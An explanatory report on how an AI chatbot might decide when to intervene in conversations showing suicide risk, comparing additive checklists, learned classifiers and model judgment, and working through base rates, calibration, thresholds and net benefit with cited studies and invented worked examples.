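*Evaluating Reasoning LLMs for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2025) found a clearer advantage for language models over older classifiers. Without any training examples, the best model, a version of Claude, chose the right severity level 73% of the time, compared with 56% for a conventional classifier. The weakest language model was right 60% of the time, so the choice of language model mattered nearly as much as the choice to use one instead of a conventional classifier.

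None of these studies compares an equal-weight checklist with an overall judgment by the same model on ordinary chatbot conversations. Designers need this test most, and a company with labelled conversations could run it in a few days.

### Learning small whole-number weights

Fitted weights usually have decimals, which makes a score awkward to check by hand. Rounding them to whole numbers makes this easier but can distort the score. If the fitted weights are 1.4, 0.6 and 0.4, rounding gives 1, 1 and 0. The first sign should count more than twice as much as the second but now counts the same, and the third no longer counts.

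*Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) describes a method called RiskSLIM that searches for good whole-number weights directly. In simplified form, it looks for the weights that minimize

average of log(1 + e^(−yS)) + C × (number of signs used),

where S is the total plus a constant, and y is 1 for a true case and −1 for a non-case. The first part is large when the score points strongly in the wrong direction. The second part charges a price, C, for every sign on the list, so a weak sign has to earn its place. The paper warns that rounding can also spoil a score's calibration in ways that are hard to fix afterwards.

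The search can be very slow. When *FasterRisk* (2022) gave RiskSLIM 15 minutes per problem, it finished on a small mammography data set but ran out of time on a credit data set whenever the score could use more than one sign. The paper's new method, also called FasterRisk, was much faster and tended to be more accurate. Both methods produce a short table of points that a clinician could read and dispute.

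RiskSLIM is a good option when a company has labelled conversations and wants a transparent score. It gives strong signs more weight than weak ones while keeping the total easy to check. However, it may drop rare signs to avoid the penalty C. For example, if only two of 1,000 training conversations contain a suicide plan, including that sign hardly changes the average error. RiskSLIM lets designers add their own conditions, and one of these should keep suicide plans in the score.

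### What studies of rubrics found

AI developers face a similar problem when they grade a model's answers. They write a list of criteria (a rubric), have a language model decide which criteria an answer meets, and add up the results. Three studies from October 2026 tested different ways of weighting the criteria. The studies scored answers, not users, and measured accuracy by how often people preferred the higher-scoring of two answers.

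Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, kept the criteria and the judgments on them fixed and changed only how the scores were combined. In the simplest version, a language model rated each criterion's importance from 1 to 5, and these ratings served as weights. This version was 73.2% accurate with one judge model and 73.0% with another. More elaborate schemes scored between 71.3% and 73.3%, so they added almost nothing. But even the simplest version used unequal weights, so the study doesn't show that equal weights are good enough.

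*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested equal weights and found that they can mislead. In one example, an answer that gets the capital of France wrong beats a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. In another, an answer wins because three overlapping criteria all reward the same recommendation.

Their solution is to ask a language model which of two criteria matters more, repeat this for every pair in both orders, and turn the answers into weights. This beat equal weights on all six benchmarks, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. The researchers chose two of the method's settings separately for each benchmark, which may have inflated these gains. When they asked a model to assign the weights directly, accuracy changed by less than one point in either direction.

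The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Weights that a model assigns directly, as in Qian and colleagues' simplest version, are hardly better than equal weights. Comparing criteria in pairs brings a modest gain, but Qian and colleagues didn't test that method.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* that an equal-weight sum treats a doubtful judgment as if it were certain, so a single misreading can reverse a close result. Their method asks about each criterion in six different wordings and gives it less weight when the replies disagree. It outperformed equal weights in all 15 combinations of judge model and benchmark, by 1.5 to 13.4 points.

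The same study also measured how much the list of criteria affects accuracy. On one benchmark, replacing criteria that people had checked with criteria written by a language model cut equal-weight accuracy from 78–80% to 50–56%, where guessing would give 50%. Better weights recovered only about one point. On a second benchmark, the loss was smaller, at 3 to 8 points, and better weights recovered 1 to 4. This is a reason for a safety team to have clinicians check the list of signs before working on the weights.

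Weighting could help a wellbeing trigger more than it helps a rubric. When a grader compares two answers, errors that affect both cancel out, but a trigger compares one user's total with a fixed cut-off, so those errors remain. Getting an essential sign wrong also has far worse consequences in a trigger.

### When mild signs outvote a suicide plan

Yang and colleagues' two examples have a close equivalent in a wellbeing score. Suppose a designer sets the cut-off at three points and gives one point to each of six signs: feeling hopeless, seeing no future, feeling trapped, having nobody to talk to, hardly sleeping, and stating a suicide plan.

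A student who has failed an exam writes, "It's hopeless, I have no future and I'm stuck here." This gets three points on an additive score, although it is one complaint worded three ways. A second user says only that they have decided how and when to kill themselves, and gets one point. A third feels hopeless, has nobody to talk to and has hardly slept for a week, and also gets three.

| User | Original total | After merging duplicates | With the plan as an overriding sign |
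|---|---|---|---|
| Student who failed an exam | 3, flagged | 1, not flagged | 1, not flagged |
| User with a plan | 1, not flagged | 1, not flagged | Flagged because of the plan |
| Isolated user who can't sleep | 3, flagged | 3, flagged | 3, flagged |

The first repair is to merge the three wordings of hopelessness into one sign, which counts once however many of them appear. This separates the student from the isolated user, who had the same total before. The second is to make the plan an overriding sign. The trigger now fires if

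plan = 1, or max(hopeless, no future, trapped) + isolated + sleepless ≥ 3.

Only three mild signs are left after the merger, so a cut-off of three requires all of them. Even if the designer lowered the cut-off to two, the student would still be below it.

Giving signs different weights isn't enough to guarantee a sensible result. On the nurses' scale that Thomas and colleagues used, a suicide plan counts for three points and suicidal intention for one. A patient with both and no other sign scores four, which counts as low risk. A patient who is hopeless, depressed and recently bereaved but hasn't mentioned suicide scores nine, which counts as high risk.

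Clinical severity levels already depend more on single overriding signs than on totals. In Feng and colleagues' data, a post with no explicit mention of suicide goes in the lowest of four levels, however many risk factors it contains. A post that expresses suicidal thoughts moves to the third level if it also mentions a plan or self-harm, and to the fourth if it mentions a suicide attempt. The scheme's weakness is that it also counts attempts from many years ago, so a designer who copies it should add a time limit.

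Giving the plan as many points as the cut-off would have the same effect as an override, as long as every sign adds points. The two differ if the score also subtracts points for protective signs, because a supportive family could then bring the total below the cut-off even though the user has a plan. They also differ if someone later raises the cut-off and forgets to raise the points for a plan. An explicit override is safer in both cases.

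Accurate reading matters more when a single sign can override the score, because one mistake is enough to flag a conversation. If the software wrongly finds a suicide plan in 0.5% of ordinary conversations, it will flag 5,000 of every million such conversations. The list of overriding signs should therefore be short and its definitions narrow. For example, "the user states a current suicide plan of their own" excludes a character's plan, a friend's plan and a plan the user abandoned years ago.

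### Signs spread over time

In separate conversations over a week, a user may mention losing their job, sleeping badly and giving away their dog. MindGuard uses earlier messages from the same conversation but keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Farinhas and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore miss patterns that develop gradually.

OpenAI's safety summaries, introduced in May 2026, are meant to fill this gap. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about earlier signs of risk, and ChatGPT uses the note later only if it is relevant to a serious safety concern. Mental health experts helped decide when the model should write a note and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

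OpenAI reported a 50% gain in ChatGPT's responses to long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but did not publish the starting rate. If the gain is relative, the earlier rate of intended responses was at most 67%, since a 50% increase on anything higher would exceed 100%. If it is in percentage points, the earlier rate was at most 50%. Either way, ChatGPT had previously failed to give the intended response in at least a third of these deliberately difficult tests.

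The gains varied by topic. When the topic was harming others, safe responses improved by 16% within a single long conversation and by 52% when the signs were spread over several conversations. OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary chats with and without the summaries.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score could mean that most summaries contain a trivial slip or that a few are badly wrong. If the scale starts at 1, OpenAI would get an average of about 4.34 if five in six summaries were perfect and one in six received the lowest mark. A false note that a user has a suicide plan would be worse than an ordinary misreading, because it would affect later conversations too.

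An additive score can also carry signs forward if old points fade. For example, the designer could set

today's total = today's new points + half of yesterday's total.

A user who shows one mild sign every day would approach a total of two but never reach it, so a cut-off of three would never flag them. Three signs in one day would reach the cut-off immediately. The user who lost their job on Monday showed three different signs in a week, but their total on Friday would be only about 1.3. Slower fading would raise that total, but it would also keep flagging people who had recovered.

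A written summary can keep information that a total loses, such as a user later saying that the crisis had passed. Accurate summaries are therefore more useful than points for following someone over time. Overriding signs, such as a stated plan, need separate treatment because their importance shouldn't halve overnight.

### Leaving the decision to the assistant

In the simplest design, the assistant decides for itself when to intervene, without a separate trigger. It already has to interpret the whole conversation to write a reply, and it can use facts that no checklist includes. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to take this context into account without overreacting in everyday chats.

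An assistant can also respond gradually, softening its tone or asking a question before it offers a phone number, while a trigger either fires or doesn't. Asking is particularly valuable because a direct question about suicidal thoughts can settle what a classifier would have to infer. Judging the signs as a whole is also cheap. In *Beyond the Flag*, the most accurate model cost about a dollar per 1,000 posts, while a pipeline of several models took nine times as long and graded severity less accurately.

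The main objection is that this judgment can be inconsistent. Song and colleagues gave GPT-5 three sets of instructions for the same task. It detected 52% of a set of posts with implied suicidal thoughts when told to act as a balanced expert, and 99% when told to be extremely sensitive. But its scores on the Reddit data imply that, with the extremely sensitive instructions, it also flagged about four-fifths of the posts from the ordinary teenage forum. Wording mattered less in *Beyond the Flag*, where three versions of the instructions for Google's Gemini gave nearly the same accuracy.

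A new model can also be worse at this task than the one it replaces. When both had the expert instructions, GPT-5 had an F1 of 85% on the Reddit posts, while the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini had 92%. In *Beyond the Flag*, Claude Fable 5 graded severity less accurately than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Judgment seems weakest when risk is moderate. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of studies of older models, found that chatbots' ratings agreed adequately with clinical standards at the extremes but failed at intermediate levels of risk. In one of those studies, GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran it assessed, however acute the risk. The nurses' checklist did little better than chance at identifying moderate risk, so a checklist doesn't necessarily solve this problem.

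It is also hard to find out why an assistant made a decision. The assistant can give a reason, but that reason may not be what produced the decision. Thomas and colleagues' model sometimes wrote explanations that contradicted its conclusions. With an additive score, a reviewer can see which signs made up the total and dispute any of them.

A checklist filled in by a language model has some of these weaknesses too, since its answers can also change with the wording or the model version. But its errors are easier to locate. After an update, a safety team could see that the new model finds fewer suicide plans but just as much hopelessness, and correct the instructions for detecting plans. If an overall judgment starts missing people, the team learns only that something has changed.

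A separate detector can also catch cases the assistant misses. Farinhas and colleagues simulated patients who revealed a crisis partway through a therapy chat. The language model GLM-4.6 carried on with ordinary therapy in 25.1% of these tests on its own, but in only 7.6% when a MindGuard classifier warned it about risky messages. GLM-4.6 had also labelled the classifier's training data and judged the results, so the true improvement may be smaller.

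A designer can use both a score and the assistant's judgment to decide when to show a helpline notice. Either one could trigger the notice, and neither could cancel a notice that the other had triggered. The assistant would cover unusual cases that the score's list leaves out, and the overriding signs would still work if a new model became less careful. This design raises more false alarms than either method alone, but no more than the sum of the two. If the score flags 3% of non-cases and the assistant's judgment flags 4%, together they flag at most 7%.

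## Turning a score into a probability

An additive score only counts signs, so a total of 6 out of 10 doesn't mean that a user has a 60% chance of being in crisis. A designer could double the total by giving each sign two points. A language model's "90% confident" has to be compared with outcomes or reviewers' labels before anyone can treat it as a probability, even though it looks more like one. If only 10 of every 100 conversations with that rating are true cases, the rating marks a group with a 10% risk, which may still be useful to know.

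A score can rank people well and still give misleading probabilities. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two models of cardiovascular risk on 2 million British patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well, with AUCs of 77.1% and 77.6%. But at the traditional threshold of a 20% risk over ten years, one model selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the other selected 206 because it overestimated their risk.

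### Why most flags can be false alarms

OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent provides a realistic base rate. For a trigger with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the formula for positive predictive value gives

(0.9 × 0.0015) / (0.9 × 0.0015 + 0.01 × 0.9985) = 0.119,

so only about 12% of the users it flags are true cases. This formula is one form of Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. The rule is easier to use with odds, which are the probability of a case divided by the probability of a non-case:

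odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity).

Before the flag, the odds are about 1 to 666. The flag multiplies them by the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, which is 0.9/0.01, or 90. The resulting odds of 90 to 666 give the same 12% probability. Raising specificity to 99.9% increases the multiplier to 900 and makes 57% of flags true. Raising sensitivity to 100% instead would increase the share of true flags only from 12% to 13%. By comparison, the multiplier for Spittal and colleagues' pooled suicide models was at most about 10.

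The table applies these figures to 1.2 billion weekly users.

| | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1.8 million | 1.8 million |
| True cases flagged | 1.62 million | 1.62 million |
| True cases missed | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| False alarms | 12 million | 1.2 million |
| Share of flags that are true | 12% | 57% |

This is an illustration, not an estimate of how ChatGPT performs. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, but its 0.15% figure dates from October 2025. The company also hasn't published its detector's error rates.

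OpenAI, in a footnote on precision (another name for positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity), compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It notes that even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A test with 99% sensitivity and specificity would flag about 100 healthy people for each sick one.

These calculations treat each user's week as a single decision, but a trigger that checks every message has many more chances to raise a false alarm. If its specificity is 99.9% per message and someone sends 50 ordinary messages in a week, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. Positive predictive value per user would then fall from 57% to under 3%. This assumes that errors are independent, but they probably cluster in the same users, such as novelists, which would make the drop smaller.

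The measured specificity also depends on which ordinary messages a test includes. Nelson and colleagues' crisis filter had a specificity of 99.2% on simulated messages but 86% on the harder NVIDIA messages. At a base rate of 0.15%, about 16% of its flags would be correct with the higher specificity and about 1% with the lower.

Nelson and colleagues made similar projections for higher base rates. On the simulated messages, 38% of the filter's flags would be true at a base rate of 0.5%, and 72% at 2%. OpenAI's general moderation model would do better at a base rate of 2%, with 90% of its flags true, but it missed 58% of the crisis messages. Its specificity was calculated from a single false alarm among 900 ordinary messages, so the margin of error for the 90% runs from 72% to 99%.

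### Correcting for a different base rate

Developers often test detectors on samples with far more true cases than real traffic, because a small random sample would contain hardly any. Half of Nelson and colleagues' simulated messages were crises, for example. Probabilities calibrated on such a sample are much too high for ordinary users. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, a paper on medical prediction, notes that Bayes' rule can correct this (2021) without retraining the model. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, give a formula that amounts to

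new odds = old odds × (odds at the new base rate / odds at the old base rate).

A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. In a test set where half the cases are positive, the base-rate odds are 1 to 1, while at a base rate of 0.5% they are 1 to 199. The corrected odds are therefore 9 to 199, or a probability of about 4%.

| Probability on a test set with half positives | At a base rate of 0.5% | At a base rate of 0.15% |
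|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| 90% | 4.3% | 1.3% |
| 99% | 33% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 83% | 60% |

The correction works because evidence multiplies the odds of being a case by how much more common that evidence is among cases than among non-cases. If that ratio is the same in the test and in real use, only the starting odds need to change. For a classifier with several classes, *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) gives an equivalent rule, in which developers multiply each class's probability by the class's new share divided by its old share, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

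The ratio won't be the same if the test's non-cases were unusually easy to recognize. If the only non-cases a classifier has seen are messages about appointments and insurance, it may give a crime novelist a probability of 0.9 far more often than the test suggests, and even the corrected 1.3% would then be too high. The assumption that the ratio stays the same also suits current states better than future events. If suicide attempts rise because more users lose their jobs, the signs may already include the job losses, and the risk for a given set of signs may not have changed.

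Researchers often skip this correction. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 167 statistical models. Of these, 41 were developed on data in which the share of cases had been artificially raised, and only one of those 41 was recalibrated to the true base rate. The original studies assessed calibration for only 15 of the 167 models.

A change of setting can make a model's predicted probabilities much less accurate. OxSATS uses 11 predictors to estimate the risk of suicide in the year after self-harm, and its developers built it on Swedish data in which 1.0% of patients died by suicide within a year. Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model*, applied it to 16,130 patients at an Oxford hospital, where 106 (0.7%) died. It still ranked patients fairly well,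 with a c-index (a measure similar to AUC) of 0.73, compared with 0.77 in Sweden. But it predicted almost twice as many deaths as occurred. The researchers attribute this to the lower death rate and a missing predictor, psychiatric medication use.

After Lagerberg and colleagues adjusted the model, the predicted and observed numbers of deaths matched. They appear to have checked it on the same patients they used to adjust it, so the match was almost guaranteed. Even with 16,130 patients, the ratio of observed to predicted deaths had a margin of error from 0.77 to 1.25.

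### Calibrating an additive score

An additive score has only a few possible totals, so a company can calibrate it by tabulating what share of conversations with each total are true cases. In this invented example, software counts how many of ten signs appear in each of 100,000 randomly chosen conversations, and reviewers find 150 true cases. No conversation has more than six signs.

| Total | Conversations | True cases | Observed rate | Rate from a fitted curve |
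|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80,000 | 44 | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 14,000 | 26 | 0.19% | 0.18% |
| 2 | 4,500 | 28 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 24 | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 250 | 17 | 7% | 6% |
| 5 | 40 | 9 | 23% | 18% |
| 6 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 43% |

Only ten conversations reached a total of six, and two of them were true cases. That result is compatible with any true rate from about 3% to 56%. The apparent drop in risk between five signs and six is almost certainly due to chance.

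The last column comes from a logistic curve, which turns totals into probabilities p with the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × total.

In this case, a is about −7.5 and b is about 1.2, so each extra point multiplies the odds by e^1.2, or about 3.3. The curve is steadier than the separate rates because it uses all 100,000 conversations to estimate only two numbers. But it assumes that every extra point has the same effect on the odds, and the top totals contain too few conversations to check that. The company could report "five or more" as one group, with 11 true cases in 50 conversations.

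Real risk scores also have few people at the highest totals. *Cumulative risk exposure and emotional symptoms among early adolescent girls* counted four risk factors, weighted equally. About 45% of the girls had none and fewer than 1% had all four, so the researchers merged the top two totals.

*Predicting self-harm in prisoners* tested an equal-weight checklist on 542 men entering prison. Of the 130 who scored five or more, six (4.6%) harmed themselves within six months, compared with 11 of the 412 who scored lower (2.7%). Only 17 men harmed themselves in total, so those rates are too uncertain to show a difference. An analysis that used each man's total score instead of a cutoff, as a fitted curve does, found that risk rose by about 40% with each point.

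High totals can mean very different levels of risk on different scores. On the Durham Risk Score, 32% of people in the top 0.6% of scores later attempted suicide, compared with 0.03% of those in the bottom 43.5%. *Development and validation of the suicide risk score* presents a score for kidney patients with a maximum of 48 points. Patients in its highest group, who score 33 or more, have an estimated ten-year suicide risk of about 6% or more.

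Once a score produces probabilities, the company should check them on new conversations, starting with the average. If the probabilities imply 150 true cases and reviewers find 75, the estimates are too high overall. The next check is the slope, β in this equation from *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*:

log odds of a true case = α + β × log odds of the predicted probability.

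Ideally, α is 0 and β is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. For example, if β is 0.5 and α is 0, a prediction of 90% corresponds to a real rate of 75%, and a prediction of 1% to a real rate of 9%. A common cause is overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in a small data set.

A plot of predicted against observed rates can show errors that are not visible in the average. The model in *Bridging assessment and treatment for repeat suicidality in prisons* predicted about 85 repeat episodes, close to the 78 that occurred. But there was some evidence that it overestimated risk for the few prisoners with the highest predictions, and an assistant using a risk score would be most likely to intervene in the conversations with the highest predictions.

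Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases and 200 non-cases for a precise plot. At a base rate of 0.15%, a random sample would need about 133,000 conversations to contain 200 cases. A company can reduce the work by labelling every conversation with a high total and only a sample of the rest. In the invented example, reviewers could label all 1,500 conversations with three or more signs and one in 20 of the others, counting each conversation in that sample 20 times. That takes about 6,400 labels instead of 100,000, but makes the rates for low totals less certain.

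Flores and colleagues point out that a trigger with a single threshold can make the right decisions even if its probabilities are inaccurate, as long as the true risk is above the threshold for everyone it flags and below it for everyone else. For example, if a company shows a helpline notice at a 2% risk, a user with a total of six should see it whether that total means a 20% or a 43% risk.

### Calibrating classifiers and language models

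Additive scores are the easiest of the three methods to calibrate, because a short table can list the probability for each total. But everyone with the same total gets the same probability, whichever signs they show. An overriding sign, such as a stated suicide plan, needs its own row because users who show it are probably much more likely to be true cases than other users with the same total.

A learned classifier gives a finer range of numbers than an additive score, and developers often adjust them by temperature scaling, which divides the log odds by a constant. A constant of 2 turns 90% into 75%, and a constant below 1 makes predictions more extreme. *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification* (Boulila, Varone and colleagues, 2026) used this method on three combined classifiers that sorted Reddit posts into anxiety, depression, schizophrenia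 and suicidal thoughts. Each classifier was already calibrated separately, but the combined predictions were still not confident enough.

That correction left an expected calibration error of only 0.33 percentage points. This is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. On another Reddit data set, however, the same system was overconfident and needed the opposite correction. Its labels were also just the forums where people had posted, so a calibrated 80% would mean an 80% chance that a post came from a particular forum, not an 80% chance that its writer was suicidal.

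A low calibration error is easy to achieve when cases are rare. At a base rate of 0.15%, a useless classifier that gave every user a probability of zero would have a calibration error of only 0.15 percentage points. A company should therefore check calibration separately among the highest-scoring conversations.

LLM judges can state their confidence as a number, but that number is often too high. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on a range of questions. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. When guessing a person's age at death to within a year, they gave themselves a 34% chance of being right, but the true chance was about 10%. Ambiguous conversations are also hard to judge,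 so a judge may be most overconfident when an accurate probability matters most for deciding whether to intervene.

Newer models vary widely in calibration. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's had little relationship to whether it was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy but was less well calibrated than Opus.

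Instructions also affect calibration. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) tested instructions that warned LLM judges they had been overconfident in the past and told them to argue both sides before deciding. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether texts were faithful to their sources, these instructions cut its calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8%. They reduced accuracy in older models but not in newer ones.

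Developers can also use token probabilities, the probabilities a model assigns to each word or part of a word as it writes. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that these were better calibrated than stated confidence for every model tested, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Hsiao found that for newer GPT models on subjective tasks, stated confidence had come to agree better with human ratings than token probabilities did. The two results don't directly conflict, because agreement with ratings is different from calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can be well calibrated on one of these signals and badly calibrated on the other. Outside developers may have to use stated confidence, because Claude has never provided token probabilities and Gemini stopped with version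 3.1 Pro.

Hsiao and *ConfidenceBench* asked judges for a whole number from 0 to 100. That scale is too coarse for rare targets, because it has nothing between 0% and 1% and so can't express a base rate of 0.15%. A judge that gave every ordinary conversation 1% would overestimate the average risk almost sevenfold.

A company can avoid this by treating the judge's number as a score and tabulating the observed rate for each value. Language models often give round numbers, which makes this easier. In Michael and colleagues' lifespan test, about 91% of the answers from models not designed for extended reasoning were rounded. A company can also use isotonic calibration, which fits a curve that can take any shape as long as it never falls. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) tried this on conflict data from Nigeria and Cameroon. Isotonic calibration reduced the Brier score, the average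 squared gap between probabilities and outcomes, by 17% and 28%, while temperature scaling hardly helped.

There is little evidence from mental health. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) included psychiatry among its 1,965 questions, and *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry* also used multiple-choice questions. Answering exam questions is very different from judging whether a user is suicidal. *Towards Cross-Task Suicide Risk Detection via Speech LLM* (2025) is closer to that task because its model detected suicide risk from speech. The model's accuracy rose when the researchers excluded its least confident predictions. None of these studies compares an LLM judge's stated probability of a crisis with clinicians' labels on ordinary chatbot conversations.

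Even a well-calibrated model may not act on its own confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models did not abstain more often when a higher penalty for wrong answers meant they should have, although their confidence remained just as informative. A company that wants decisions to follow an LLM judge's probabilities should apply the threshold in separate software.

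### After a model update

Calibration can fail after a model update even if the score's rules stay the same. In the invented example, 7% of conversations with a total of four were true cases. If a new model wrongly reported one extra sign in half of all conversations, the group with a total of four would contain 125 of its original conversations and 600 that used to have a total of three. Only about 3% of that group would be true cases, but the old table would still give 7%.

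A rise in the average total could also mean that more users are in distress. The company can tell which by running both versions of the model on the same stored conversations, since any difference in the totals must come from the model. If only the base rate has changed, adjusting the constant a in the logistic curve may be enough, but a change in how the model interprets signs may require a new curve. LLM judges also need rechecking, because Hsiao found that advice based on one generation of models can fail on the next.

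### Calibration within groups

A probability can be right on average but wrong for particular groups. For example, a model might assign a probability of 10% to each of 1,000 conversations, 100 of which are true cases. If 99 of those cases are among the 900 conversations in English and one is among the 100 in Portuguese, the real rates are 11% and 1%. The model may be scoring ordinary Portuguese idioms as signs of hopelessness.

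*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* recommends reporting calibration separately for important groups, such as ethnic groups and regions. For an assistant, language and age are obvious additions. Each group needs enough true cases for a reliable check, and these are hard to collect for less common languages. The company also has to know or infer which group a user belongs to.

Flores and colleagues note that calibration can conflict with other definitions of fairness. If a trigger had a sensitivity of 80% and a positive predictive value of 25% in two groups with base rates of 2% and 0.2%, it would raise false alarms for 4.9% of the non-cases in the first group and 0.5% in the second. The company could equalize those rates only by accepting a different sensitivity or positive predictive value for each group.

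## Choosing the threshold and the response

A company with well-calibrated probabilities still has to decide how high a probability must be before the assistant acts, and that depends on the action. A 2% chance that a user is suicidal is reason enough to show a helpline number, but hardly anyone would phone the user's mother on that basis.

### The threshold rule

Let H be the harm of acting on a non-case and B the benefit of acting on a true case, both compared with doing nothing. If p is the probability that a user is a true case, acting brings an average benefit of p × B and an average harm of (1 − p) × H. The assistant should act when

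p × B > (1 − p) × H.

Solving for p gives

p > H / (H + B).

Only the ratio of H to B matters, so a designer can set H to 1 and ask how many false alarms are worth accepting to reach one true case.

An unneeded helpline notice briefly annoys the user. If the designer would accept 200 of those to reach one person who is thinking about suicide, H is 1, B is 200, and the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. A false alert to another person may frighten a relative and reveal something private. If the designer would accept only four of those for each true case, H is again 1, B is 4, and the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. The unit of harm differs between the two cases because a false alert does far more damage than an unneeded notice.

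These values are judgments, and people will disagree about them. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor has a threshold of 10% and treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. A designer could similarly ask clinicians and people who have been through a crisis how many interventions they would accept to reach one user who needs help.

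The notice and the alert can use the same score with different thresholds. In the invented example of 100,000 conversations, 0.6% of those with two signs were true cases, so the notice should start at two. Of the 50 conversations with five or more signs, 11 (22%) were true cases, so the alert could start at five. The alert threshold is uncertain, because a sample this small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 35%. The company would also have to calculate the rates separately for the alert's narrower target.

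The designer's estimate of B can be rough. Each extra sign in the example multiplies the odds by about 3.3, so a tenfold error in B moves the cut-off by only about two points. If B were 20 instead of 200, the threshold would be 4.8% and the notice would start at four signs.

### Net benefit

The same ratio lets a company compare whole triggers, such as a score and a classifier. *Decision curve analysis* (2006), by Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin, introduced a measure called net benefit for this purpose. It counts the true cases a trigger finds and subtracts the false alarms, after converting them at the rate that the threshold implies:

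net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t),

where n is the number of people and t is the threshold probability. At a threshold of 20%, t / (1 − t) is 1/4, so four false alarms cancel out one true case. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the example of a man who would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer but not at a lower one. His choice implies that a missed cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

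The table gives net benefit per 100,000 conversations in the invented example.

| Act at a total of | True cases reached | False alarms | Net benefit of notice | Net benefit of alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 11 | 39 | 11 | 1 |
| 4 or more | 28 | 272 | 27 | −40 |
| 3 or more | 52 | 1,448 | 45 | −310 |
| 2 or more | 80 | 5,920 | 50 | −1,400 |
| 1 or more | 106 | 19,894 | 7 | −4,868 |
| Any total | 150 | 99,850 | −349 | −24,813 |

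The notice is most useful when it starts at two signs, where its benefit equals that of reaching 50 true cases with no false alarms. Starting at one sign would reach 26 more true cases but would wipe out most of the benefit. A company could easily make this mistake, because 0.53% of all the conversations it flagged would be true cases, which is just above the threshold. That average includes 14,000 conversations with a single sign, of which only 0.19% were true cases, so the company has to apply the threshold to each total separately.

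The alert is barely worth sending even at five signs, so this score isn't good enough to decide on alerts by itself.

Net benefit can also show that different responses need different detectors. At a base rate of 0.15%, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity finds 135 true cases per 100,000 users and raises about 1,000 false alarms. A detector with 60% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity finds 90 true cases but raises only about 100 false alarms. For the notice, the first detector is better, with a net benefit of 130 against 90. For the alert, the first does more harm than good (−115), while the second has a net benefit of 65.

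A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the net benefit of acting on everyone and of acting on no one. This is useful when people disagree about H and B, because one trigger may be best at every threshold anyone considers reasonable.

### Whether low predictive value makes a trigger useless

Some psychiatrists think any risk-based trigger is pointless when the outcome is rare. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) draws mainly on a 1983 study by Alex Pokorny, in which 96.3% of high-risk predictions of suicide were wrong and more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group. It argues that services should give every patient an adequate standard of care instead of sorting patients by risk. *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* makes a similar case and reports that up to 99.8% of patients rated high risk will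 not die by suicide in the near future.

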